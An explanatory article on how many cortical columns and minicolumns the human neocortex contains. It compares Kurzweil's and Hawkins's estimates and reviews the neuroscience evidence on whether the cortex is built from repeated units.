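# Counts of cortical columns and minicolumns in arguments about AI and brain computation

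## What columns and minicolumns are

The neocortex is the folded, mostly six-layered sheet of tissue, 2 to 3 mm thick, that forms most of the human cerebral cortex. Two writers on AI have described it as many copies of a single processing unit and estimated how many there are. In *How to Create a Mind* (2012), the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil estimates about 300 million "pattern recognizers", each a group of about 100 neurons that learns and detects one pattern. In *A Thousand Brains* (2021), Jeff Hawkins, co-founder of the research company Numenta, estimates about 150,000 "cortical columns". Kurzweil's figure is about 2,000 times Hawkins's.

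Much of the gap between counts comes from what is being counted. Neuroscientists use the word "column" for vertical groupings of neurons that range from a strand a few cells wide to a block about a millimetre across, and the number that fit into a sheet of cortex falls steeply as their width increases.

### Layers, areas and vertical wiring

The neocortex makes up about 80% of the human brain (Kaas, 2013, *Evolution of Columns, Modules, and Domains in the Neocortex of Primates*). Anatomists divide this sheet of tissue into areas across its surface and layers through its depth. Areas, such as the primary visual cortex, differ in their inputs and outputs. Kaas gives 20 or 30 areas for some mammals and perhaps more than 200 for humans. Layers differ in the cells they hold and in where those cells send their signals. Signals from the senses pass through the thalamus, a relay structure deep in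 the brain, and arrive mostly in layer 4. Neurons in layer 4 pass activity up to layers 2 and 3, which connect to other cortical areas and to layer 5 below. Neurons in layer 5 send output to structures below the cortex.

A signal has to cross the layers, and much of the wiring runs in that direction. Kaas writes that neurons stacked in a vertical array are more densely connected to one another than neurons lying side by side in a layer. As a result, the neurons in a narrow array respond to much the same stimuli, particularly stimulation of the same spot on the skin or the retina. There are also many horizontal connections, because axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output, branch sideways within the layers and run well past the edge of any one array.

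### How Mountcastle found columns

Vernon Mountcastle, a neurophysiologist at Johns Hopkins University, introduced the idea of the cortical column in the mid-1950s and set out the evidence in a 1957 paper. He recorded from single neurons in anaesthetised cats, in the somatosensory cortex, which receives signals from the skin, the joints and deeper tissue. Heartbeat and breathing move the surface of the brain, so a fixed electrode soon loses its cell. *The life of the cortical column* (Haueis, 2016) describes how Mountcastle's group solved this with a liquid-filled chamber over the exposed cortex, which absorbed the movement and let them hold a recording for hours.

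For each neuron, Mountcastle found which part of the body he had to stimulate and what kind of stimulus was needed. Some neurons fired when he bent the cat's hairs, others when he pressed the skin, rotated a joint or stimulated the deep tissue. He called these kinds of stimulus "modalities". When the electrode went in at nearly a right angle to the surface of the cortex, the neurons along its path usually shared one modality and responded to almost the same patch of the body, from the top of the grey matter to the bottom. Neurons along a second vertical path close by might have a different modality.

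The other half of the evidence came from slanted electrode paths. An electrode that travels 0.7 mm through the tissue at 45 degrees also moves 0.5 mm sideways. Along such paths, the patch of body the neurons responded to shifted gradually, while their modality stayed the same for a short run of neurons and then switched abruptly. Mountcastle concluded that neurons of one modality form vertical columns, at most 0.5 mm wide, through all the layers, and that columns of different modalities are intermingled like a mosaic.

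Few people believed Mountcastle's account of columns at first. Neuroanatomists of the time thought about the cortex in terms of its horizontal layers, and according to Haueis even Mountcastle's co-workers asked him to leave their names off the paper. He also had little anatomical evidence. When he and the anatomist Tom Powell repeated the work in macaque monkeys, their recordings changed modality about every 500 micrometres, but the stained tissue showed no border at those places. A column in Mountcastle's original sense is a pattern in what neurons respond to, and nobody had seen one under a microscope.

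David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel applied the idea to vision. In 1958, after hours without a response from a cell in a cat's visual cortex, they saw it fire rapidly when the edge of a glass slide happened to cast a thin moving shadow on the animal's eye. They found that many neurons there respond to a line or edge at one particular angle, and that this angle stays roughly constant along a vertical path. They called these vertical groups of neurons "orientation columns". They also found "ocular dominance columns", whose neurons respond mainly to one eye. The two kinds differ in size, with da Costa and Martin (2010), in *Whose cortical column would that be?*, giving 0.1 mm for an orientation column in the cat and 0.5 mm for an ocular dominance column. Neither kind looks much like a column in the macaque, where ocular dominance columns are long stripes and orientation columns are narrow slabs that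 curve through the tissue.

In 1974 Hubel and Wiesel added a larger unit, the hypercolumn, which holds a full set of orientations and one column for each eye. In one recording from a monkey's cortex, the orientation changed by about 10 degrees for every 25 to 30 micrometres the electrode moved sideways. Covering all 180 degrees takes 18 such steps, which makes a hypercolumn about 0.5 mm wide.

### Three structures under one name

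Haueis traces the term "minicolumn", the last to appear, to an essay Mountcastle published in 1978. Haueis's explanation is that the groupings in the recordings were half a millimetre or more across, while the vertical patterns anatomists could see in stained tissue were only 25 to 50 micrometres wide. Mountcastle proposed that the wider column consists of many of these narrow ones.

| Structure | Width | Neurons | Evidence that identifies it |
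|---|---|---|---|
| Minicolumn | 30 to 50 micrometres | roughly 80 to 120 | strands of cell bodies and bundles of vertical fibres in stained tissue |
| Cortical column | usually 0.3 to 1 mm | roughly 5,000 to 60,000 | recordings in which neurons on a vertical path respond to similar stimuli |
| Hypercolumn | about 0.5 to 1 mm in monkey visual cortex | tens of thousands, or more than 100,000 | recordings and stains that reveal a full cycle of orientations and both eyes |

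Minicolumns arise from the way the cortex grows. In the embryo, new neurons migrate outward from the cells that produced them and settle in radial lines. Sister neurons from the same parent cell form synapses with each other more readily than with unrelated neurons. In an adult brain, the lines sometimes appear as rows of cell bodies separated by paler, fibre-rich tissue. Kaas puts the diameter of minicolumns at 30 to 50 micrometres and adds that any functional boundary between neighbours is unlikely to be sharp. *The fractal brain*, a 2022 review, gives an average of 80 to 100 neurons per minicolumn and notes that minicolumns differ considerably in size and composition. In the primary visual cortex of primates, the number is more than twice as high.

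The table's neuron counts for the cortical column come from estimating how many minicolumns fit inside it. If a minicolumn is 40 micrometres wide and contains 100 neurons, a square column 0.3 mm on a side holds about 56 minicolumns, or 5,600 neurons, and one 1 mm on a side holds 625 minicolumns, or 62,500 neurons. These counts fit reasonably well with the "tens of thousands" of neurons per column in *Columnar connectome*, a 2019 review. The hypercolumn figure is rougher because it depends on the higher density of the visual cortex.

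The number of units that fit into the cortical sheet falls with the square of their width. Haueis and Margulies (2026), in *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience*, describe the minicolumn as lying within a 30-micrometre radius, whereas most authors give about 30 micrometres as the diameter. This is probably a slip, but a count based on it would be only a quarter of the usual figure, because a unit twice as wide covers four times the area. On the ranges in the table, a cortical column covers between 36 and 1,100 times the area of a minicolumn. Switching from minicolumns to cortical columns could therefore explain a factor of at most about a thousand in the gap between Kurzweil's and Hawkins's counts, and the rest has to come from how each writer arrived at his figure.

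Authors use the word "column" on its own for all three structures, as Haueis and Margulies show. Kaas sometimes prefers "module", on the grounds that the shapes are often not columnar. Other authors use "macrocolumn" for either a cortical column or a hypercolumn, which overlap in width. The neuroscientist Pasko Rakic criticized the confusion in *Confusing cortical columns* (2008), calling the size, cell composition and function of the various types "dramatically different". From here on, "minicolumn", "cortical column" and "hypercolumn" have only the meanings in the table.

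### Three claims about columns

Writers on the subject also tend to run together several claims that need different evidence.

The most modest claim is that the neocortex has vertical structure. Neurons form strands, connections run densely across the layers, and in many places the neurons above and below one another respond to similar stimuli. Rakic wrote that columnarity in this broad sense "has never been in doubt". But vertical structure alone does not imply that the cortex consists of a definite number of units.

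The *columnar hypothesis* holds that the neocortex is made of discrete, repeated vertical modules of similar size and structure. Swindale (1990), in *Is the cerebral cortex modular*, lists Mountcastle, János Szentágothai and John Eccles among the eminent supporters of the hypothesis. Any count of columns assumes something like this hypothesis, because counting units requires deciding where each one ends. Neuroscientists still dispute whether columns are units in this sense.

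The *common cortical algorithm* is the claim that the modules in every part of the neocortex perform the same basic computation. Mountcastle proposed it in a 1978 essay in *The Mindful Brain*, a book he shared with the biologist Gerald Edelman. He wrote that there is "nothing intrinsically motor about the motor cortex, nor sensory about the sensory ...". On this view, the visual cortex deals with sight because its input comes from the eyes, and the motor cortex controls movement because of where its output goes. Mountcastle based the proposal partly on cell counts, which had found about 110 neurons in a small standard cylinder of tissue in almost every area examined, and partly on the embryology of the vertical strands.

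It is not entirely clear how strong a claim Mountcastle intended. In 1978 he wrote that the processing function of the modules is "qualitatively similar" in all regions. Hawkins, in his earlier book *On Intelligence* (2004), called the essay "the Rosetta stone of neuroscience" and took it to mean that all regions perform a common algorithm. The website Information Philosopher objects that Mountcastle never went that far, which seems fair, because two circuits can process signals in a similar way without running the same algorithm. In *The columnar organization of the neocortex* (1997), Mountcastle allows that modules may vary in their "mode of neuronal processing" between one "large entity" of the brain and another, and asserts a basic similarity only within an entity. This claim is much weaker than the 1978 one if an entity is a single cortical area, but about the same if it is the whole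 neocortex.

The columnar hypothesis could also be true without a common cortical algorithm, and vice versa. Modules that look alike might compute different things in different areas, much as identical chips can run different programs. Or the cortex might perform the same computation everywhere but be a continuous sheet with no modules to count.

The idea of a common algorithm appeals to people who want to build intelligent machines. Mountcastle pointed out that working out the local circuit anywhere in the neocortex would be "of great generalizing significance", and Swindale thought modules had an obvious appeal because a finding about one would hold for the whole cortex. The human neocortex has about 20 billion neurons, but an engineer would need to understand a circuit of only about 100 if Kurzweil is right, or about 130,000 if Hawkins is right (20 billion neurons divided among 150,000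 columns). The larger figure is roughly twice the top of the table's range for a cortical column. The engineer would then copy the circuit and connect the copies, and the number of units in the cortex would determine how many copies to build.

*How uniform is the neocortex?*, a forum post for readers interested in AI, contrasts this picture with an older one, in which the regions of the neocortex do fundamentally different things and took hundreds of millions of years to evolve. An engineer who accepted the older picture would have to work out each region separately, and knowing the number of columns would help little.

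## How the 300 million and 150,000 figures were reached

Kurzweil and Hawkins estimated the number of units rather than counting them in brain tissue. Kurzweil divided an estimate of the neurons in the neocortex by an assumed number of neurons per unit. Hawkins's figure amounts to the area of the cortical sheet divided by an assumed area per unit. The size each man assumed depends on what he thought a unit does.

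### Kurzweil's arithmetic

Kurzweil starts from cortical columns. Laub (2012), in *Book Review*, quotes the passage from *How to Create a Mind*, which gives the human neocortex about half a million columns, each two millimetres high, half a millimetre wide and containing about 60,000 neurons. Kurzweil then offers "a rough estimate" of 100 neurons for each pattern recognizer within a column. The calculation is:

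500,000 columns × 60,000 neurons per column = 30 billion neurons

30 billion neurons ÷ 100 neurons per recognizer = 300 million recognizers

The columns are used here only to calculate the total of 30 billion neurons. A million columns of 30,000 neurons would give the same answer, so the result depends on the total number of neurons and on the figure of 100. Laub also quotes an encyclopedia entry that gives the same half million columns and 60,000 neurons per column, which suggests that Kurzweil was using widely circulated figures.

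### What a recognizer does

*Kurzweil's Pattern-Recognition Theory of Mind* (2014), a blog post about the book, uses the word "apple" to explain how a recognizer works. A recognizer's inputs come from recognizers for simpler patterns, in this case letters. Its output is an axon that fires when the pattern is present and connects to the recognizers for larger patterns that contain that pattern. The recognizer for the letter A therefore connects to recognizers for many words, so none of them needs its own description of an A.

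Signals also travel down the hierarchy. Once a reader has seen A, P, P and L, the "apple" recognizer sends a signal that lowers the E recognizer's firing threshold, so even a smudged E will set it off. A downward signal can also raise a threshold. Forte Labs' *a pattern recognition theory of mind*, a popular summary, gives the example of a man who believes his wife is in Europe and so needs more evidence than usual to recognize her at the grocery store.

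The hierarchy consists of connections between recognizers all over the neocortex, which is only one recognizer deep, so its levels are not physically stacked. Kurzweil also places learning in these connections. Laub quotes him as saying that genes largely fix the wiring inside each recognizer, while experience changes the wiring between recognizers.

On this theory, the number of recognizers limits how much a person can know. Kurzweil puts the capacity of the neocortex in the low hundreds of millions of patterns, about one per recognizer, many of them near-duplicates. A loved one's face might take up thousands of recognizers, for different angles, expressions and lighting. In *How to Make a Mind*, Kurzweil (2013) describes 300 million as "as much as could be squeezed into our skulls" and expects artificial extensions to supply billions or trillions more. In *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?*,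 an interview with O'Keefe (2013), he imagines someone borrowing 10 billion recognizers for a few seconds to run a complex search. If each recognizer actually had 1,000 neurons, Kurzweil's estimate of human capacity would fall by a factor of ten.

### Why 100 neurons

The figure of 100 is the weakest step in the calculation. Kurzweil draws on the neuroscientist Henry Markram for the general idea of a small, prewired unit. Markram compared groups of neurons to Lego blocks that each hold a piece of innate knowledge. The comparison also appears in *A synaptic organizing principle for cortical neuronal groups*, a 2011 study from Markram's laboratory. The researchers found that pyramidal neurons, the most common type in the neocortex, form groups of "a few dozen" that are similar across animals. They speculated that memories come from combining these groups.

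This gives some support for small units, but not for units of 100 neurons. Kurzweil's 30 billion neurons, divided into groups of 36, would make more than 800 million recognizers.

Dividing by the size of a group also assumes that each neuron belongs to only one group. Ecker, Egas Santander and colleagues (2024), in *Cortical cell assemblies and their underlying connectivity*, point out that a neuron can take part in several "cell assemblies", groups of neurons that are active together. If groups overlap, the calculation needs another term:

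number of groups = neurons × groups per neuron ÷ neurons per group

If each neuron belonged to three groups of 100, 30 billion neurons would form 900 million groups. Cell assemblies may not be the same as Markram's groups or Kurzweil's recognizers, but Kurzweil's calculation would also give too low a count if his recognizers shared neurons.

The evidence is mixed on whether learning changes the inside of a group. *Computing the size and number of neuronal clusters in local circuits*, a follow-up from the same line of research, reports that the synapses within these groups are on average already at full strength, which would make them poor places to store new memories. This fits Kurzweil's view. In a computer model described in *Biologically inspired load balancing mechanism in neocortical competitive learning*, however, groups form regardless of the input, but experience keeps reshaping them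 throughout life.

Kurzweil does not seem to have equated the recognizer with the minicolumn, although both have about 100 neurons and Forte Labs treats them as the same thing. According to *Kurzweil's Pattern-Recognition Theory of Mind*, he departs from Mountcastle by treating recognizers as interwoven, with no physical boundaries, and a column as just a large collection of them. Markram's groups are not minicolumns either. Their neurons typically lie more than 100 micrometres apart, at least twice the width of a minicolumn, and several groups occupy the same space. So even a perfect count of minicolumns would not confirm that there are 300 million recognizers.

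### Hawkins's arithmetic

Hawkins works from area. In a passage from *A Thousand Brains* that appears in *Thoughts on Hawkins’ “A Thousand Brains”*, a programmer's review, he puts about 100,000 neurons and 500 million synapses beneath one square millimetre of neocortex. The human neocortex covers about 1,500 square centimetres, roughly the size of a dinner napkin. At one column per square millimetre:

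150,000 square millimetres ÷ 1 square millimetre per column = 150,000 columns

These figures imply 15 billion neurons in total, with an average of 5,000 synapses each, and about 75 trillion synapses.

Hawkins's columns do far more than Kurzweil's recognizers. *Jeff Hawkins on neuromorphic AGI within 20 years*, a blog post based on an interview and several of Numenta's papers, describes each column as learning its own models of a great many objects, with no single master model of an object elsewhere in the brain. When someone touches a coffee cup with four fingers, each fingertip sends input to different columns. Each column compares what its finger feels with the objects it knows and predicts what the finger will feel as it moves. The columns then exchange signals until they settle on the same object, which Hawkins calls "voting".

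To predict what a finger will feel next, a column must track where the finger is on the cup. Hawkins proposes that it does this with something like grid cells, neurons that help animals track their position in a room. The blog post illustrates the idea with three rings of 9, 10 and 11 neurons, with one neuron active in each. A step to the right moves the activity one place along every ring, and a step to the left moves it back. Because no two of these numbers share a factor, the combination of active neurons repeats only after 9 × 10 × 11 = 990 steps, so 30 neurons can distinguish 990 positions. Hawkins adds more cells to represent how one object sits relative to another, such as a picture printed on a mug. Since every column contains all these cells, it makes sense that his unit is so much larger than Kurzweil's.

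But the theory does not obviously require a column of exactly one square millimetre. The blog post warns against taking the columns too literally, because neighbouring columns have no sharp boundary between them. Square columns 0.5 mm on a side would number 600,000, and columns 0.3 mm on a side about 1.7 million. Widths of 0.3, 0.5 and 1 mm are all within the usual range for a cortical column.

### The two counts on one scale

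Converting both sets of figures to the same units removes most of the disagreement.

| | Kurzweil | Hawkins |
|---|---|---|
| Unit counted | pattern recognizer | cortical column |
| Neurons per unit | 100 | 100,000 |
| Number of units | 300 million | 150,000 |
| Cortical columns | 500,000 | 150,000 |
| Neurons in the neocortex | 30 billion | 15 billion |
| Groups of 100 neurons | 300 million | 150 million |
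| Neurons per square millimetre | about 240,000 | 100,000 |

Kurzweil's figure is 2,000 times Hawkins's because Kurzweil assumes twice as many neurons in total and uses a unit one-thousandth the size. Kurzweil's units contain 100 neurons each, and Hawkins's contain 100,000.

That remaining factor comes from the neuron densities they assume. Half a million square columns, each half a millimetre wide, would cover 125,000 square millimetres, not far from Hawkins's 150,000. Kurzweil assumes more than twice as many neurons under each square millimetre as Hawkins does.

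The two theories also put pattern recognition at different levels. Hawkins thinks a single neuron can recognize dozens to hundreds of patterns. Most of a neuron's synapses are too far from the cell body to make the neuron fire, but when 10 to 40 neighbouring ones are active together, they prime it to fire slightly sooner. At 100 patterns per neuron, the 15 billion neurons in Hawkins's 150,000 columns could recognize 1.5 trillion patterns, 5,000 times as many as Kurzweil's 300 million recognizers.

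Commonly cited estimates for the human neocortex run from 21 to 26 billion neurons, while a lower, widely used count for the cerebral cortex is about 16 billion. Hawkins's total of 15 billion is just below this range, and Kurzweil's 30 billion is above it. With 16 to 26 billion neurons, Kurzweil's method would give 160 to 260 million recognizers. This correction is small compared with the uncertainty about how many neurons make up a recognizer.

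### Estimates of minicolumns

A third figure, about 200 million minicolumns in the human neocortex, often appears alongside these two. It is close to what Mountcastle's dimensions imply. In *Is the cerebral cortex modular*, Swindale quotes Mountcastle's minicolumn as about 30 micrometres across, with about 110 cells. A cylinder that wide covers about 707 square micrometres of cortex. Ignoring the gaps between cylinders, 150,000 square millimetres would hold about 212 million of them, with 23 billion neurons.

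Mountcastle once suggested there might be as many as 600 million minicolumns. At 110 neurons each, they would contain 66 billion neurons, more than twice even Kurzweil's total.

Writers who start from 200 million minicolumns often put 50 to 100 of them in each cortical column, which gives 2 to 4 million columns, at least 13 times Hawkins's figure. These columns are much smaller than his, with roughly 5,500 to 11,000 neurons each. They are about the size of the columns that the anatomist János Szentágothai described, which were 200 to 300 micrometres across and would cover the area of about 44 to 100 of Mountcastle's minicolumns. Swindale himself, however, describes the larger module as "a few hundred" minicolumns. With 300 per column, there would be about 670,000 columns, which is close to Kurzweil's half million. Differences in what size of column is being counted could therefore account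 for the range in published counts, from 150,000 to 4 million.

### Counting fibre bundles under the microscope

All the figures so far come from dividing one estimate by another. Wallace, Zobay and colleagues (2022), in *The large numbers of minicolumns in the primary visual cortex*, came closer to a direct count. They used silver to stain myelin, the fatty sheath around many axons, in tissue from the primary visual cortex of humans, chimpanzees, gorillas, guinea pigs, rats, mice, ferrets, a hedgehog and a pig. In humans and the other great apes, they saw long bundles of fibres running from layer 3 down to the white matter, and they assumed that each bundle marks one minicolumn. In rats and mice, they saw only short stretches of bundle, mostly within one or two layers, and did not measure the spacing.

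The researchers cut the tissue in two directions. In slices at right angles to the surface, the bundles look like parallel lines, and the researchers measured the distance between neighbouring ones. The human average was 33.5 micrometres. If every bundle is at the centre of a cylinder of that diameter, there are 1,135 bundles per square millimetre. In slices parallel to the surface, the bundles look like dots, which the researchers counted. Two human slices had 314 and 422 per square millimetre, an average of 368.

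The two cutting planes gave human densities that differ by a factor of three. Part of the difference comes from the formula, which ignores the gaps that round cylinders leave when packed together. Bundles 33.5 micrometres apart can't be packed more densely than about 1,030 per square millimetre. Sampling probably matters too, because both of the parallel slices came from one man's brain, and in one of them the density doubled over 2.5 mm. But the bundles in an upright slice from the same brain were 37.6 micrometres apart, which the formula converts to about 900 per square millimetre, so most of the difference remains. The two methods agreed much better for gorillas (1,568 and 1,287) and chimpanzees (1,746 and 1,243), and it isn't clear why the human results are so much further apart.

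Extending the human densities over 150,000 square millimetres would give about 170 million minicolumns from the upright slices and 55 million from the parallel ones. Neither number is a serious estimate for the whole neocortex, because the primary visual cortex is not typical and some cortical areas have no such bundles. Still, the threefold difference suggests how uncertain a count can be even when researchers agree on what they are counting. The number of neurons per bundle also varies. Using the spacing from upright slices, Wallace and colleagues calculated 222 neurons per minicolumn in the human primary visual cortex, 172 in the chimpanzee and 101 in the macaque.

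They also found that, across the species they compared, the total number of bundles in the primary visual cortex closely tracked the sharpness of the animal's vision (R² of 0.97). They suggest that the number of minicolumns may be a better guide to computing power than the density of neurons. However, the distance between bundles had almost no relationship with visual sharpness (R² of 0.0005). The correlation must therefore come largely from the size of the visual cortex, whose area in one hemisphere ranges from 2.5 square millimetres in the mouse to 2,300 in the human. Any feature spread fairly evenly across the cortex would probably show a similar pattern.

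The comparison between humans and chimpanzees seems to give better evidence for minicolumns, but only when the bundles are counted in upright slices. The two species see about equally sharply, although the human visual cortex is almost 50% larger, and the upright slices give similar totals of 2.6 million bundles per hemisphere in humans and 2.7 million in chimpanzees. The parallel slices give about 850,000 bundles for humans and 1.95 million for chimpanzees.

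## Whether the cortex is built from repeated columns

A count of columns is a useful guide to building a neocortex only if the columnar and common cortical algorithm hypotheses are both correct. For that, the neocortex must divide into separate units, the units must be alike in every area, and they must all perform the same computation.

Kurzweil and Hawkins rely on these claims to different degrees. Kurzweil's recognizers interweave, so his argument doesn't require boundaries between them, but it does require each one to have about 100 neurons. Hawkins's argument requires every square millimetre of neocortex to do the same kind of work.

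*The cortical column: a structure without a function* (2005), by the visual neuroscientists Jonathan Horton and Daniel Adams, argued against the idea that the column is a basic unit of the cortex. The paper appeared fifty years after Mountcastle's discovery and has been debated ever since.

### Where one column ends

Mountcastle knew that his columns had no visible edges, and he introduced the minicolumn partly to address this. According to Haueis and Margulies, he proposed that neurons in a narrow vertical strand connect more strongly with one another than with neurons to either side, so the wiring would separate the strands. Early anatomical work supported him, but later work with better methods did not. Haueis and Margulies cite da Costa and Martin's 2010 review, which found that about 90% of the synapses in a minicolumn connect it with neurons more than 100 micrometres away, a distance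 of two or three minicolumns.

Even a wider column gets most of its excitatory input from outside. In the cat's primary visual cortex, neurons outside a column 200 micrometres across supply 92% of the excitatory synapses near its middle, and the share is still 76% for a column 800 micrometres across. A unit could take most of its input from outside and still be a unit, as a computer chip does. But Mountcastle proposed using the density of the wiring to show where a unit ends, and it can't show that if most of the input comes from outside.

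In many areas, neurons' responses don't divide the cortex into columns either. Haueis and Margulies give the example of the primary auditory cortex, which has several maps of sound features, but often only in particular layers. In MT, a visual area that responds to motion, neurons' preferred direction of motion does not change in discrete steps, and neurons sensitive to depth lie in patches that do not form columns. In the motor cortex, according to *The inevitable inequality of cortical columns*, neurons that move one joint cluster together, but the cluster directly above or below may move a different joint.

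Separate units are clearest in rodents. Each large whisker on a rat's face has its own patch of layer 4, where the neurons form a barrel shape with a relatively hollow middle. *Sensing and processing whisker deflections in rodents* describes a grid of these barrels that matches the rows and arcs of whiskers on the snout. Each barrel, together with the layers above and below it, forms the column for one whisker. *How do you wire a brain?* calls barrels the de facto prototype for a cortical column, though it also mentions signs of smaller subdivisions inside them and sideways connections to neighbouring barrels.

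However, barrels may have distinct edges because whiskers are separate objects, unlike the continuous surfaces of the skin and retina, and not because of any general plan of the cortex. Haueis and Margulies, following Horton and Adams, also note that cats, raccoons and beavers have whiskers but no barrels, and that guinea pigs have barrels but do not sweep their whiskers back and forth as rats do.

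Some defenders of columns rely more on connections than on sharp boundaries. Anna Wang Roe, in *Columnar connectome*, describes columns about 200 micrometres wide, each with its own set of connections. When researchers inject a tracer into a single orientation column, it spreads along the axons and labels nearby columns with similar preferred orientations, forming a star-shaped pattern. Similar patterns, with patches 200 to 300 micrometres across, appear in areas for touch, movement and planning. Roe accepts that preferred orientation shifts continuously across the cortex, but argues that fitting maps of several features into one sheet breaks the continuous map into column-sized pieces.

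The tracer studies are good evidence that small patches of cortex connect with specific partners, but weaker evidence that the cortex is tiled with fixed units, because a patch of tracer shows where axons end and a unit's boundary may be elsewhere. Roe also says that few studies have examined single columns and that data from outside the visual cortex are limited.

Numenta's reply to Horton and Adams drops the idea of walls between columns. *The Cortical Column*, a thread on the company's forum, reproduces a summary of their paper from Numenta's annotated bibliography. The summary concerns HTM (hierarchical temporal memory), a theory Numenta developed before the one in *A Thousand Brains*. In HTM the unit of processing is a layer of cells, and the theory requires dense wiring between minicolumns. The cells within a minicolumn only have to respond to similar incoming signals and inhibit one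 another. They need not stand in a straight line, since neocortical tissue is "more like tapioca and less like wood".

This answers the objection about wiring but makes the counts harder to justify. The same summary describes larger columns as groupings that probably arise through learning, are not strictly required, and could vary widely without harming the theory. If that is right, the number of larger columns depends partly on what a brain has learned, and it is hard to see why there should be 150,000.

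### Whether the units are alike

The main evidence that columns are alike comes from counts of neurons. Rockel, Hiorns and Powell (1980), in *The basic uniformity in structure of the neocortex*, counted every neuron in a strip of tissue 30 micrometres wide and 25 micrometres thick, from the surface of the cortex down to the white matter. They sampled six areas in mice, rats, cats, macaques and humans. Larger brains have a thicker cortex but more widely spaced neurons, and these differences cancelled out, so nearly every area in every species had about 110 neurons in the strip. The exception was the primary visual cortex of primates, with 268 in macaques and 259 in humans.

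They counted only about 170 neurons per strip in the visual cortex of one macaque, then discovered that the sections had accidentally been cut 15 micrometres thick instead of 25. A strip that thin should contain about 160 neurons, so the count gave them some extra confidence in the method.

Rockel and colleagues chose the width of their strips partly because it was close to that of the narrowest functional column, and they suggested that the column might also be a unit of structure and development. The counts alone don't establish this, because a sheet without columns would also have the same number of neurons in every strip if its neurons were evenly spread.

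Other researchers have since disputed the uniformity. Herculano-Houzel, Collins and colleagues (2008), in *The basic nonuniformity of the cerebral cortex*, compared nine primate species and a tree shrew and found that the number of neurons beneath a square millimetre of cortical surface varied threefold. This number rose in proportion to how densely the neurons were packed, and a thicker cortex did not make up for looser packing. In his commentary, *Confusing cortical columns*, Rakic accepted this as a convincing refutation of the 1980 result.

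Carlo and Stevens (2013), in *Structural uniformity of neocortex, revisited*, then repeated the original experiments with modern stereology, which estimates the number of cells in a volume from samples, and confirmed the counts. *The elephant brain in numbers* replies that they covered only five species. It gives averages of 10,752 neurons beneath a square millimetre of cortex in elephants, 80,064 in humans and 122,998 in squirrel monkeys. A column one millimetre square would therefore have about seven times as many neurons in a human as in an elephant.

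For the average human figure, the two sides are closer than the argument suggests. Rockel and colleagues did not correct their counts for shrinkage, but they measured it in a human brain and found that processing had shortened the tissue by 18%. Outside the visual cortex, their human strips had about 104 neurons on average:

104 neurons ÷ 750 square micrometres ≈ 139,000 per square millimetre of processed tissue

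139,000 × 0.82² ≈ 93,000 per square millimetre of fresh tissue

That is about 16% above the 80,064 in the elephant paper, and both are near Hawkins's 100,000. Kurzweil's figure of about 240,000 is close to the corrected figure only for the primary visual cortex, which is about 232,000.

Differences within a single brain are a bigger problem for the idea that the cortex is built from identical units. Even by Rockel's numbers, human primary visual cortex has about 2.5 times as many neurons per square millimetre as the rest of the cortex. *The human cerebral cortex is neither one nor many* cites further evidence that the number varies within individual cortices. Barrels vary too, although they are the best candidates for discrete units. In a single rat, the number of neurons per barrel column rises about 2.5-fold from the upper whiskers to the lower ones. The number of thalamic neurons serving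 each whisker rises in almost the same proportion, so the size of a barrel column seems to scale with the amount of input it receives.

Even equal numbers of neurons would not make the circuits alike. Wallace and colleagues describe measurements of pyramidal neurons in layer 3 of macaques and marmosets. In the primary visual cortex, these cells' dendrites, which receive signals, spread over a small area, branch simply and have few spines, the small bumps where most excitatory synapses form. All three measures increase from one visual area to the next towards the front of the brain. A neuron with more spines can take in more inputs, so 100 neurons at the front of the brain may do more than 100 at the back.

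Rakic's complaint about the word "column" also matters here. Researchers may define columns by cell arrangement, connections, myelin, staining, gene activity or function, and these criteria may not pick out the same tissue. Rakic rejected a fixed number of neurons per column but kept the column as a unit of function. Roe quotes him as writing that the neurons in a column "act as basic functional units", in association areas as well as sensory and motor ones.

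Hawkins's supporters reply that the similarities matter more than the differences. One contributor to the forum thread on *Confusing cortical columns* gives two reasons, both from Mountcastle. The first is that people learn many things that evolution never selected for, which suggests a general-purpose circuit. The second is that the human neocortex grew so quickly, in "tens of thousands of years" according to the contributor, that new kinds of circuit had no time to evolve, so it must have grown by copying an existing one.

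The dates in the second argument are wrong. Mahon (2024), in *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, reports that the skull's capacity grew from about 450 to at least 1,350 cubic centimetres over roughly three million years. This leaves much more time for circuits to change, although copying may still have been easier. Mahon also finds that cell types, the electrical properties of pyramidal neurons and their organisation into circuits are remarkably consistent across marsupial and placental mammals, which is better evidence for the defenders. But mammals could share these features without having a cortex built from blocks of a standard size.

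### What columns do

Horton and Adams, quoted by Haueis, came to "the disappointing realization that the column may have no function". They compared animals that have a kind of column with animals that lack it. If orientation columns were necessary for detecting the angle of a line, animals without them should do it badly or not at all. Rats and squirrels have no orientation columns, but they have neurons that are highly selective for orientation. In a rat's visual cortex, neurons that respond most to different angles are mixed together, apparently at random.

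Squirrel monkeys allow an even closer comparison, because ocular dominance columns vary within the species. About 30% of the squirrel monkeys in the studies that Horton and Adams reviewed had no such columns, and some others had them in only part of the primary visual cortex, despite intact vision. *Monocular Cells Without Ocular Dominance Columns* (Adams and Horton, 2006) reports, from recordings in nine squirrel monkeys, that neurons that respond to one eye can exist without columns to group them. Outside the main input layer, neurons were more likely to respond to both eyes than in macaques, whether or not the animal had the columns.

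More demanding tests might find a visual task on which the monkeys without columns do worse. Still, the comparison is good evidence that ocular dominance columns are not necessary for ordinary sight. It is less informative about minicolumns, which rodents also have. Horton and Adams dismissed those separately, as probably "simply remnants of foetal development".

If columns do no computing, they need some other explanation. *Möbius-strip-like columnar functional connections are revealed in somato-sensory receptive field centroids* quotes Purves and colleagues, who regarded columnar patterns as "an incidental consequence of the rules of synapse formation". Columns might instead save wiring, since neurons that need to communicate can use shorter axons if they sit together. The same circuit would still work if its neurons were scattered but kept their connections.

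The wiring of the mouse visual cortex supports the idea that connections matter more than position. Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, compared neurons' responses with a map of their synapses and found that neurons with similar responses are more likely to connect, both within and between layers and areas. Mice have no orientation columns, so this selective wiring does not depend on them.

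Bush and Mainen (2015), in *Columnar Architecture Improves Noise Robustness in a Model Cortical Network*, simulated one square millimetre of layers 2 and 3 of the cat's primary visual cortex to test what a columnar layout might add. Two pyramidal neurons were more likely to connect if they were close together and if they preferred similar stimuli. With the neurons in columns, these rules produced more tightly linked groups than with the random layout found in rodents. The columnar network then settled faster and more accurately on the right pattern when the input was noisy. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that columns have no function. It does not show that the column is a unit of computation, because the study compared two ways of arranging neurons in a network, and the columnar one gained only speed and accuracy.

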